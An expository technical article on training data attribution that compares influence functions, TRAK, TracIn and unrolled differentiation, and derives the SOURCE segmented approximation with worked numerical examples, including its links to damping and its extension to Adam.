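# Segmented approximations to unrolled differentiation for training data attribution

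## Attributing a model's behaviour to its training examples

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example affects a chosen behaviour of a trained machine learning model. Researchers use it to find mislabelled data, explain odd predictions and decide what to train on. Its methods trade accuracy against computing resources. Unrolled differentiation follows an example's effect through every training step and normally requires a record of them all. Influence functions require only the finished model, but they assume that training ran to completion. As a compromise, segmented methods divide the training run into a few stretches, summarise each stretch by averages and chain the summaries together. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, the main segmented method.

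### The counterfactual question

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, and its developer wants to know which training images are responsible. Responsibility is usually defined counterfactually, as how much the output on the photograph would change if the model were retrained without a given image. The photograph is called the query, and the number computed on it is called the measurement. The measurement may be the loss (a penalty for wrong predictions), the margin (how much higher the model scores the correct class than the others) or, in regression, the absolute error.

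Write $\mathcal{D}$ for a training set of $N$ examples, $\theta^\star(\mathcal{D})$ for the parameters that training on it produces, and $f(z_q, \theta)$ for the measurement on query $z_q$. The leave-one-out score of training example $z_m$ is then

$$\tau_{\text{LOO}}(z_q, z_m) = f\big(z_q, \theta^\star(\mathcal{D} \setminus \{z_m\})\big) - f\big(z_q, \theta^\star(\mathcal{D})\big).$$

Computing this for every example takes $N$ extra training runs. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, considered that demanding even at $N \approx 100$. The standard image dataset CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and language models train on far more examples. Practical methods therefore estimate the answer without retraining, and nearly all of them use derivatives.

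### Gradients, curvature and checkpoints

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model by repeatedly averaging the gradients of a small random batch of examples and moving the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate controls how far they move. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point during training.

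The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue measures the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends, along the corresponding direction. In a high-curvature direction, a small step away from the minimum raises the loss a lot, and gradient descent converges quickly. In a low-curvature direction, the parameters can move a long way with little effect on the loss, and gradient descent makes slow progress. Attribution methods differ mostly in how they treat these low-curvature directions.

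### Influence functions

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Remove one example and the rest no longer cancel, so the minimum shifts to a place where they do. Influence functions estimate the size of that shift. They come from the robust statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to deep learning. The score is

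$$\tau_{\text{IF}}(z_q, z_m) = \nabla_\theta f(z_q, \theta^\star)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z_m, \theta^\star),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $H$ the Hessian of the average training loss. Dividing the score by $N$ gives the predicted change in the measurement when $z_m$ is removed.

The rightmost factor in the product, the training example's gradient, is the pull on the parameters that disappears when the example is removed. The inverse Hessian converts this lost pull into a movement of the parameters by dividing each component by the curvature in its direction, so the movement is larger where the curvature is low. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal. The query gradient on the left then converts the movement into a change in the measurement.

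Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ on each point. The optimum is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the point 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the formula predicts that removing the point will change $\theta$ by $-6/4 = -1.5$. The mean actually falls to 2, a change of $-2$. The formula is a first-order approximation, exact only for an infinitesimal change in the example's weight, and here it gives $(N-1)/N$ of the true effect, where $N$ is the number of points. The error is therefore a quarter of the true effect with four points, but would be negligible with fifty thousand.

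The serious problem is that the derivation assumes the loss is twice differentiable and has a unique minimum, and that training has found that minimum. Neural networks typically violate the last two assumptions, and in practice researchers use whatever parameters training ended with. Koh and Liang tested how much this affects accuracy. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, where the assumptions hold, predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 iterations, the correlation was still 0.86. That figure deserves some caution, because they measured the "actual" change by removing an example and continuing training from the existing parameters for another 30,000 steps. As Bae and colleagues point out, when a network has not converged, such a test can pick up the effect of the additional training rather than of the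 missing example.

Away from a minimum, some of the Hessian's eigenvalues may be negative or close to zero, and inverting them gives meaningless or enormous values. The standard fix is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue before the inversion, so that a direction with curvature $\sigma$ receives weight $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$ instead of $1/\sigma$. For example, two directions with curvatures 10 and 0.001 have undamped weights of 0.1 and 1,000. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the first weight barely changes, while the second drops to about 91.

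Researchers usually combine damping with a switch to the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, so adding any positive $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, define influence functions this way from the start. The classical derivation does not determine how large $\lambda$ should be. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their convolutional network, and Bae and colleagues used 0.00000001 in their comparisons. The choice matters because damping suppresses the low-curvature components of the scores, which Wang and colleagues found essential to good estimates when they projected their scores onto subspaces of different curvature.

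### TRAK and TracIn

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel; Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) avoids the full Hessian by replacing the network with logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good closed-form estimate of leave-one-out effects. It treats the trained network as approximately linear in its parameters, which turns each example's gradient into a feature vector for the regression. These vectors have as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK uses a random projection to compress them to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which makes the analogue of the Hessian easy to invert. It then averages over several trained models, each with its own random projection. Park and colleagues reported that, on an image task and a language task, TRAK could match datamodels, which learn attribution scores from thousands of actual retrainings,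 with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation. For each model in the average, though, TRAK uses only the final checkpoint, a limitation it shares with influence functions.

TracIn uses the training run but no curvature. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with an ideal quantity: every time training uses example $z_m$, note how far the query loss drops in that step, and add up the drops. Summed over all training examples, these credits equal the total fall in query loss from the start of training to the end. Each drop is roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, and since nobody wants to replay every step, the practical version evaluates the product only at $C$ saved checkpoints:

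$$\tau_{\text{TracIn}}(z_q, z_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{C} \eta_k \, \nabla_\theta f(z_q, \theta_k) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z_m, \theta_k).$$

This method is simple and takes little compute. On CIFAR-10 with deliberately corrupted labels, the top fifth of its ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with under 50% for influence functions computed on the last layer alone. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) objects that the ideal quantity assumes plain SGD with one example per batch, which is unrealistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that evaluating gradients only at selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

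A deeper mismatch is that TracIn measures what an example contributed during training, not what would change if it were removed. Garima and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it an advantage. If the training set holds two copies of an image, deleting one may change nothing, but the model clearly learned something from the two together, and TracIn credits both. That credit is misleading for anyone who wants to predict the effect of a removal. TracIn also counts each improvement when it happens, without accounting for whether later training undid it.

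### Unrolled differentiation

Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of a training example forward through training. It gives example $z_m$ the weight $1 + \epsilon$ in every batch where the example appears, so $\epsilon = 0$ is the actual run and $\epsilon = -1$ is a run without the example. A small change in $\epsilon$ slightly shifts the parameters produced by the first update that uses $z_m$. The next update starts from the shifted parameters and computes slightly different gradients, which changes the shift. This continues to the last step, with a new contribution each time $z_m$ is used again. The derivative of the final parameters with respect to $\epsilon$ combines all these effects.

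The effect of a single update on an existing displacement depends on curvature. Along a direction with positive curvature $\sigma$, an ordinary small step with learning rate $\eta$ removes a fraction $\eta\sigma$ of the displacement. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, each step halves the displacement, and about a thousandth is left after ten steps. At a curvature of 0.01, each step removes only a thousandth, so the displacement lasts for a long time. An example seen early in training can therefore have a lasting effect along directions of low curvature but almost none along directions of high curvature.

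Hara and colleagues introduced this approach for models trained with SGD. They define an example's influence as the difference between the real training run and a counterfactual run that has the same starting point and batches but omits that example's gradient. At every training step, their algorithm saves the learning rate, the full parameter vector and a list of the examples in the batch. To explain a query, it starts with the query gradient at the end of training and works backwards through the saved steps. At each step, it corrects the gradient for curvature and computes a contribution for every example in the batch. The method doesn't require a convex loss or a finished optimisation, which suits common practice because many developers stop training when held-out error is lowest rather than when training loss is.

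Differentiating backwards through training requires a stored copy of the model's parameters from every step. The largest language model in the experiments of Bae and colleagues has 120 million parameters and takes about half a gigabyte per copy at four bytes a parameter, so a run of 10,000 steps would fill nearly five terabytes. They report that the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had 300,000 parameters. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) avoid this storage by computing the derivative forwards, during training, with memory that does not grow with the length of the run. But the forward calculation tracks a separate displacement for each example or group considered for removal, so it is poorly suited to ranking a whole dataset.

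Unrolling is also an approximation, because it computes the exact derivative at $\epsilon = 0$ and then extrapolates linearly to $\epsilon = -1$. Hara and colleagues prove an error bound for non-convex losses, but it grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. It therefore guarantees very little over a long run, and the case for unrolling on neural networks has to rest on experiments.

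### Scoring an attribution method

Experiments need a yardstick, and leave-one-out retraining is a poor one, because the effect of a single example is usually smaller than the random variation between training runs. Park and colleagues proposed removing many examples at once. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) works as follows. Draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training set, each containing a fixed fraction of it, often half. Retrain on each subset and record the measurement on the query. Separately, predict the measurement for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

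$$\text{LDS}(z_q) = \rho\Big(\big\{\mathbb{E}_\xi[f(z_q, \theta(S_j, \xi))]\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z \in S_j} \tau(z_q, z)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the orderings, and $\xi$ stands for the random choices in training. The reported figure is an average over many queries. Papers differ in their sign conventions, but for this calculation a positive $\tau$ must mean that including the example raises the measurement.

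In an invented case, a method gives four training examples, A, B, C and D, the scores 3, 1, −2 and 0.5 for the margin on a query. Retraining the model on five subsets of two examples each gives five margins.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Margin after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4.0 | 5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| A, D | 3.5 | 4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| B, D | 1.5 | 3 | 0.9 | 2 |
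| A, C | 1.0 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| C, D | −1.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula gives $1 - 6 \cdot 4 / (5 \cdot 24) = 0.8$. A perfect ordering would score 1, and random guessing would score 0 on average.

The expectation over $\xi$ matters because training is random. The seed fixes the initial parameters and the order of the batches, so different seeds give different models from the same data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. If the single run on A and D had ended with a margin of 0.5 when the average over many runs is 2.6, the LDS in the table would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 with the same attribution method. Bae and colleagues therefore retrained on each of 100 subsets between 5 and 100 times, depending on the task, and compared predictions with the averages.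 For their regression tasks this came to 10,000 training runs per dataset. Ensembling, which averages the attribution scores over models trained with different seeds, also improves the predictions.

### Two situations that strain a single checkpoint

An underconverged model is one whose training stopped well before the loss reached a minimum. The gradients at its final checkpoint do not cancel, so the balancing argument behind influence functions does not apply. The error is largest in directions of low curvature. For example, in 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 0.001, gradient descent covers about 1% of the distance to the minimum, so removing an example can have only about 1% of its eventual effect. An undamped influence function gives the full eventual effect, which is about 100 times too large. A well-chosen $\lambda$ could correct for this, but choosing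 it requires the learning rate and the number of steps, which the final checkpoint does not contain.

Sequential training means training on one dataset and then on another, as when a developer pretrains a language model on general text and fine-tunes it on a narrower collection. The final parameters may no longer be optimal for the first dataset, because a network's performance on earlier data tends to get worse as it trains on new data. The influence function formula has no term for the stage at which an example appeared. For influence functions and TRAK, Bae and colleagues worked around this by pooling the two datasets and treating them as one, which in effect assumes that the final model is optimal on both. How much of a first-stage example's effect survives depends on the length, learning rate and curvature of the second stage, but the pooled calculation leaves out the length and learning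 rate.

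## Deriving the segmented formula from the full training run

Bae and colleagues derive SOURCE for plain SGD and then extend it to optimizers such as Adam. They start from the exact unrolled derivative and simplify it until it can be computed from a few averages per segment. Below, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $L$ is the number of segments.

### The exact sum over training steps

At each of $T$ steps, SGD draws a batch of $B$ examples. Let $\mathcal{L}_k$ be the average loss on batch $k$, and let $\delta_k$ count how often $z_m$ appears in that batch. With the weight $1+\epsilon$ on $z_m$, the update becomes

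$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k\Big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_k(\theta_k) + \frac{\epsilon\,\delta_k}{B}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta_k)\Big),$$

where the parameters at every step now depend on $\epsilon$.

Setting $\epsilon=-1$ removes the example's gradient without replacing it, whereas a real retraining run would put another example in its place in the batch. To first order, that replacement adds the same amount to every example's score, so it does not change the ranking.

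Differentiating both sides at $\epsilon=0$ gives a rule for how the displacement $d\theta_k/d\epsilon$ changes in one step:

$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\epsilon} = (I-\eta_k H_k)\,\frac{d\theta_k}{d\epsilon} \;-\; \frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\, g_k.$$

Here $H_k$ is the Hessian of $\mathcal{L}_k$, and $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss on $z_m$ at the current parameters. The matrix $I-\eta_kH_k$ is the Jacobian of the step, so it maps a small shift in the parameters before the step to the resulting shift after it. The last term is the shift that $z_m$ adds at this step, which is zero whenever the example is absent. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the same rule with the sign of this term reversed, so that it directly tracks the effect of removing the example.

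Applying the rule from the first step to the last gives the exact unrolled sum,

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon} = -\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\,J_{k+1:T}\,g_k, \qquad J_{k+1:T} = (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1}).$$

Each term is the change $z_m$ makes to the parameters at one step, multiplied by the Jacobians of all the later steps. Hara and colleagues derived the same sum differently. They subtracted the real run from the run without $z_m$ and approximated the difference between the two runs' gradients by the Hessian times the difference between their parameters.

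A one-parameter model illustrates the sum. Its loss is $(\theta-x)^2$, which has curvature 2, and it trains on the points 0 and 2 with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per batch. Training starts at $\theta=2.5$ and uses 0, then 2, then 0 again, so the parameter moves to 2.0, stays there, and ends at 1.6. The gradient at the first step is 5, so the point 0 lowers the parameter by $0.1\times5=0.5$. Each of the two later steps multiplies this change by $1-0.1\times2=0.8$, which leaves 0.32 at the end of training. The gradient at the last step is 4, so the point lowers the parameter by another 0.4, and no later step shrinks this change. The derivative therefore predicts that removing the point will raise the final parameter by $0.32+0.4=0.72$.

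Rerunning the three steps without the point's gradients gives a final value of 2.4, an increase of 0.80. The derivative's estimate differs from this because, at the last step, it shrinks the earlier displacement using the removed point's curvature. Every method based on the unrolled sum has this first-order error.

Theory gives only weak bounds on the size of the error. Besides their loose bound for non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues prove one for strongly convex losses that does not grow without limit. Its main term, however, is the largest displacement that the lowest curvature would permit, so the bound is always at least $\sqrt2$ times as large as the estimate. It ensures that the error fades as the effect fades, but does not show that the estimate is accurate at any given moment.

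The sum also depends on accidents, such as when $z_m$ came up and which batches followed. Bae and colleagues remove these by taking the expectation over batch order,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon}\right] = -\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_k\,J_{k+1:T}\,g_k\big].$$

The derivation holds the initial parameters fixed. Two hidden units of a network can swap roles without changing its outputs, so averaging parameters across different initialisations would mix unrelated units. SOURCE approximates the expectation because estimating it directly would take many training runs, each with a saved record of every step.

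### Replacing the steps in a segment by averages

Divide the run into $L$ consecutive segments, where segment $\ell$ covers the $K_\ell$ steps from $T_{\ell-1}$ up to $T_\ell$. Let $S_\ell$ be the product of all the step Jacobians in the segment. Let $r_\ell$ be the sum of the pushes that $z_m$ gives during the segment, each carried forward to the segment's end:

$$r_\ell = \sum_{k=T_{\ell-1}}^{T_\ell-1}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\,J_{k+1:T_\ell}\,g_k.$$

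With three segments, the derivative for a single run is exactly $-(r_3 + S_3r_2 + S_3S_2r_1)$, which regroups the terms of the unrolled sum. The first approximation comes from moving the expectation over training runs inside the products.

The first assumption is that segments are independent, which allows the expectation of a product such as $S_3S_2r_1$ to be replaced by the product of the expectations. This replacement can introduce error when segments are correlated. Suppose half of all runs pass through a steep region, where each of two consecutive segments preserves 10% of a displacement, and the other half pass through a flat region, where each preserves 90%. On average, 41% of the displacement remains after both segments, but multiplying the two segments' averages of 50% gives only 25%. When runs differ in this lasting way, the formula understates how long early effects persist.

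The next step, the stationary approximation, assumes that within a segment all the Hessians share one mean $\bar H_\ell$ and all the gradients of $z_m$ share one mean $\bar g_\ell$. Individual batches can still differ by any amount, provided that the means do not drift. If they do drift, the remedy is to use more and shorter segments, which takes more computation and memory. Bae and colleagues also replace the learning rates in a segment with their mean $\bar\eta_\ell$.

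The derivation separately assumes that steps within a segment are independent, just as it assumes that segments are independent of each other. This is partly true by construction, since SGD draws a fresh batch at each step. But the parameters hardly move between steps, so unusually high curvature in the Hessian at one step tends to persist at the next. The derivation neglects these correlations. It also treats the presence of $z_m$ in a batch as unrelated to the Jacobians of later steps, although training on $z_m$ changes the parameters at which those Jacobians are evaluated.

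On average $z_m$ appears $B/N$ times in a batch, so the batch size cancels and a factor of $1/N$ appears in its place:

$$\mathbb{E}[S_\ell]\approx(I-\bar\eta_\ell\bar H_\ell)^{K_\ell},\qquad \mathbb{E}[r_\ell]\approx\frac1N\sum_{j=0}^{K_\ell-1}\bar\eta_\ell\,(I-\bar\eta_\ell\bar H_\ell)^{j}\,\bar g_\ell.$$

The index $j$ counts the steps that remain in the segment after a push. The right-hand expression is a geometric series, which sums to $\big(1-(1-\bar\eta_\ell\sigma)^{K_\ell}\big)/\sigma$ along a direction with curvature $\sigma$. The last approximation replaces the power with an exponential, $(1-\bar\eta_\ell\sigma)^{K_\ell}\approx\exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\sigma)$.

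Averaging the learning rates and switching to the exponential both introduce very little error in ordinary conditions. Over 100 steps along a direction with curvature 0.01, half at a learning rate of 0.15 and half at 0.05, the exact share of a displacement that survives is 0.9048. A constant rate of 0.1 and the exponential both give the same value to four decimal places. At a curvature of 1, all three values are below 0.0001.

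The exponential fails only when the learning rate is almost too high for training to be stable. If $\eta\sigma=1.99$, each step flips the sign of the displacement and shrinks it by 1%, so more than a third remains after 100 steps, while the exponential gives practically zero.

A general guarantee is harder to find. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) studies gradient descent alongside its limit for infinitely small steps, in which the same exponential appears, and quotes a standard bound on the gap between the two. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 with a largest curvature of 1, that bound is about 1,100 times the length of the initial gradient. Calculating the gap directly gives at most 0.02 times that length, so the approximation is fine here even though the bound is too loose to be useful. The statistical assumptions deserve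 more suspicion, because algebra alone can't establish how far a real network's gradients and Hessians drift or correlate.

### A single segment and its implied damping

Two functions of curvature now summarise a segment:

$$F_S(\sigma)=\exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\sigma),\qquad F_r(\sigma)=\frac{1-\exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

$F_S$ gives the share of an existing displacement that survives the segment, and $F_r$ gives the weight that the segment puts on the example's mean gradient. Applying either function to the matrix $\bar H_\ell$ keeps its eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue $\sigma$ with the function's value at $\sigma$. This gives the matrix $\bar S_\ell=F_S(\bar H_\ell)$ and the vector $\bar r_\ell=F_r(\bar H_\ell)\,\bar g_\ell$.

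In steep directions, the exponential approaches zero and $F_r$ approaches $1/\sigma$, the weight in an undamped influence function. In flat directions, $F_r$ levels off at $\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell$, the sum of the learning rates in the segment. There the method adds up learning rate times gradient, much as TracIn does, except that it always uses the query gradient from the end of training. The two functions depend on the number of steps and the learning rate only through their product, so 1,000 steps at 0.01 give the same values as 100 steps at 0.1.

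The exponential grows in directions of negative curvature. With $\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell=10$ and $\sigma=-1$, it exceeds 22,000. Bae and colleagues avoid this growth by using the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

The levelling-off of $F_r$ resembles damping. The damped weight $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ is also close to $1/\sigma$ in steep directions and flattens out at $1/\lambda$ in flat ones. The two ceilings agree if

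$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell}.$$

Bae and colleagues illustrate the match with a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, for which $\lambda=0.1$. The formulas give these values at four curvatures:

| Curvature $\sigma$ | Share that survives, $F_S$ | Segment term, $F_r$ | Plain inverse, $1/\sigma$ | Damped inverse, $1/(\sigma+0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.32 | 10 | 5.00 |
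| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.52 | 100 | 9.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 9.95 | 1,000 | 9.90 |

At a curvature of 0.001, the plain inverse is again 100 times too large, but the damped inverse is within 1% of the segment term. At a curvature of 0.1, though, the damped inverse is about a fifth too low.

Ali and colleagues compared early stopping in least squares with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so adds a constant to the eigenvalues before inversion, as damping does. An inequality from their paper implies that the segment term is always between 1 and 1.2985 times the damped inverse, whatever the curvature and the length of the segment. The discrepancy is largest at $\sigma\approx1.8\lambda$, where the damped weight is 23% too low.

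No constant $\lambda$ removes the discrepancy altogether. Ali and colleagues do give the penalty that would make the two sides of their comparison equal, and it varies with curvature. In the notation used here,

$$F_r(\sigma)=\frac{1}{\sigma+\lambda(\sigma)},\qquad \lambda(\sigma)=\frac{\sigma}{\exp(\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\sigma)-1}.$$

In the example, this implied damping is 0.095 at a curvature of 0.01, 0.058 at 0.1, and 0.00005 at 1. It is nearly $1/(\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell)$ in flat directions and almost zero in steep ones, because gradient descent has already converged along the steep directions.

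Wang and colleagues explain the resemblance with the Neumann series, a standard way to compute the product of an inverse matrix and a vector as a sum. The sum in $\mathbb{E}[r_\ell]$ has the same form, with one term for each training step. An infinite series would give $\bar H_\ell^{-1}\bar g_\ell$ exactly. Training stops after $K_\ell$ steps, and cutting the series short in this way has an effect like damping.

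With a single segment, the length of training and the learning rate determine the damping $\lambda$, so nobody has to choose it by hand. Doubling the number of steps halves $\lambda$. The remaining difference from an ordinary damped influence function is that $\bar H_\ell$ and $\bar g_\ell$ are averages over the run, while the influence function takes both from the final checkpoint.

Bae and colleagues used a damping value of 0.00000001 for the influence functions in their comparisons. Under the formula, damping this light would suit a run of a billion steps at a learning rate of 0.1. They chose it to stay close to TRAK, which uses no damping, and to avoid numerical problems. But SOURCE and their influence-function baseline therefore differ in damping as well as in the number of segments.

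### Chaining the segments

Putting the segment terms together gives the central formula of SOURCE:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon}\right]\approx-\frac1N\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar S_L\,\bar S_{L-1}\cdots\bar S_{\ell+1}\,\bar r_\ell.$$

For the last segment, the product of $\bar S$ matrices is empty and drops out. The preprint by Bae and colleagues includes the factor $1/N$ both in its definition of $\bar r_\ell$ (equation 20) and in front of this sum (equation 22). Taken literally, this divides by $N$ twice, which makes every predicted change $N$ times too small but does not alter a ranking. Wang and colleagues leave $1/N$ out of the segment term and apply it once, as do the definitions above. For a model trained on one dataset after another, $N$ is the size of the dataset the example came from.

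Multiplying by the query gradient gives the attribution score,

$$\tau_{\text{SOURCE}}(z_q,z_m)=\nabla_\theta f(z_q,\theta_T)^\top\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar S_L\cdots\bar S_{\ell+1}\,\bar r_\ell,$$

and dividing the score by $N$ gives the predicted change in the measurement when $z_m$ is removed, as it does for influence functions.

The score is easiest to evaluate backwards from the end of training. The calculation starts with the query gradient, applies $F_r$ for the last segment, and takes the dot product with the example's mean gradient in that segment. It then multiplies the original query gradient by $\bar S_L$ and repeats the procedure with the result one segment earlier. Hara and colleagues similarly carry a query vector back through training, but they move it one training step at a time, whereas SOURCE moves it one segment at a time, over $L$ segments.

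SOURCE also does not need the list of examples in each batch. Because it averages over batch order, it requires only that $z_m$ was in the data during the segment. As a result, it cannot distinguish an example that appeared in the first step of a segment from one that appeared in the last, even if their effects in the actual run were very different.

A simple check on the formula is to cut a uniform stretch of training in two. Take two segments of 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, with the same mean gradient and a curvature of 0.01 in both. Each segment adds 9.52. Of the first segment's contribution, 90.5% survives the second, which leaves 8.61, and the total is 18.13. A single segment of 200 steps gives $(1-e^{-0.2})/0.01$, which is also 18.13. The agreement is exact for any curvature, because

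$$e^{-a}(1-e^{-a})+(1-e^{-a})=1-e^{-2a}.$$

Extra segments therefore change nothing unless the averages differ between them.

The damped inverse fails this test. Wang and colleagues substitute it for $F_r$ in their variant of SOURCE because their iterative solver can compute a damped inverse but not a matrix exponential. They keep the exponential for the share that survives. On the same example, this variant gives a total of 17.32 with two segments and 16.67 with a single long one. The error is modest, and shorter segments reduce it, but the choice of boundaries slightly affects the variant's scores even when nothing about training has changed.

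### Momentum, Adam and other preconditioned optimizers

Few modern networks are trained with plain SGD. Many use momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous update to each new one. Each gradient then affects its own update and all later ones, with weights $1,\beta,\beta^2$ and so on, which add up to $1/(1-\beta)$. Bae and colleagues account for this by multiplying the learning rate by $1/(1-\beta)$. With the usual $\beta=0.9$, the 100 steps in the example count as 1,000, and the implied damping falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

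Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that parameter's gradient, so parameters with small gradients get relatively larger steps. This is equivalent to multiplying the batch gradient by a preconditioner, a matrix $P_k$ that is diagonal for Adam. The Jacobian of a step becomes $I-\eta_kP_kH_k$, and the push from $z_m$ becomes $\frac{\eta_k}{B}\delta_kP_kg_k$.

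The derivation then runs as before, with the additional approximation that the preconditioner keeps a fixed value $\bar P_\ell$ throughout a segment. The derivative also treats $P_k$ as given, which ignores a smaller effect. Removing $z_m$ would change $P_k$ as well, because Adam computes its preconditioner from past gradients, including those of $z_m$.

One technical obstacle remains. The product $\bar P_\ell\bar H_\ell$ is generally not symmetric, so its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular and the two spectral functions do not apply to it as neatly. Bae and colleagues get round this by splitting the preconditioner into two square roots and working with the rescaled Hessian $\tilde H_\ell=\bar P_\ell^{1/2}\bar H_\ell\bar P_\ell^{1/2}$, which is symmetric:

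$$\bar S_\ell=\bar P_\ell^{1/2}\,F_S(\tilde H_\ell)\,\bar P_\ell^{-1/2},\qquad \bar r_\ell=\bar P_\ell^{1/2}\,F_r(\tilde H_\ell)\,\bar P_\ell^{1/2}\,\bar g_\ell.$$

The functions $F_S$ and $F_r$ are the same as for SGD, and the chained sum does not change. Replacing $F_r$ by its damped counterpart gives

$$\bar r_\ell\approx\big(\bar H_\ell+\lambda\bar P_\ell^{-1}\big)^{-1}\bar g_\ell,\qquad\lambda=\frac{1}{\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell}.$$

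SGD gives every direction the same damping, whereas Adam gives each parameter its own, inversely proportional to its effective learning rate. Suppose that two parameters both have curvature 0.01 and do not interact, that $\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell=10$, and that the preconditioner multiplies the first parameter's gradient by 1 and the second's by 100. Their damping constants are then 0.1 and 0.001, and their damped weights are 9.09 and 90.9. The exact segment terms are 9.52 and 99.995. The second parameter has in effect trained 100 times as long, so its response to removing an example is nearly complete by the end of the segment.

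In the extreme case, the optimizer's preconditioner is the inverse Hessian. K-FAC approximates this, using an approximate Hessian to speed up training. With the exact inverse, the rescaled Hessian is the identity, every direction converges at the same rate, and the segment term reduces to $(1-e^{-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell})\,\bar H_\ell^{-1}\bar g_\ell$. This is an undamped influence function multiplied by a constant, even if training stopped early. The appropriate amount of damping therefore depends on the optimizer as well as on how long it ran.

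For models trained with AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, Bae and colleagues approximate the preconditioned formula in practice. They approximate the Hessian with EK-FAC, which compactly gives its eigenvectors and eigenvalues layer by layer, but rescaling by $\bar P_\ell$ changes the eigenvectors. They therefore compute the exponential from a diagonal approximation to the Hessian and use EK-FAC only for $\bar H_\ell^{-1}\bar g_\ell$.

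This shortcut can fail in flat directions, where $F_r$ stays finite only because its numerator and denominator shrink together. They may not do so when they come from different approximations. A diagonal entry of the Hessian is a weighted average of its eigenvalues, so it will often overstate the curvature of the flattest directions. With $\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell=10$ and no preconditioning, a direction whose curvature is 0.001 should have a weight of 9.95. If the diagonal approximation puts the curvature at 0.01 in the numerator while the denominator still uses 0.001, the weight becomes 95.2.

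## What theory predicts about when segments matter

The segmented formula and an influence function give different scores only when the final parameters still depend on the path training took. The formula therefore predicts that dividing a run into segments should improve attribution in those cases and change nothing in others.

### The long-training limit

Suppose a model trains on one dataset until its parameters settle near a minimum, and the last segment covers only the settled period. As this segment gets longer, $F_S(\sigma)$ tends to zero for every positive curvature and $F_r(\sigma)$ tends to $1/\sigma$. The earlier segments then stop contributing to the score, which becomes $\nabla_\theta f^\top\bar H_L^{-1}\bar g_L$. Because the parameters barely move in the last segment, its averages match the values at the final checkpoint, so this score is the undamped influence function. Bae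 and colleagues therefore expect unrolling and influence functions to perform similarly on models trained close to convergence.

The effect of earlier training fades at different rates in different directions. Reducing it to 1% of its size requires $\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\sigma\approx4.6$, where $\sigma$ is the curvature in that direction. At a learning rate of 0.1, that takes 46 steps where the curvature is 1 and about 46,000 steps where it is 0.001. The loss curve can level off long before the lowest-curvature directions have converged, so the advantage of segments should shrink gradually as training continues.

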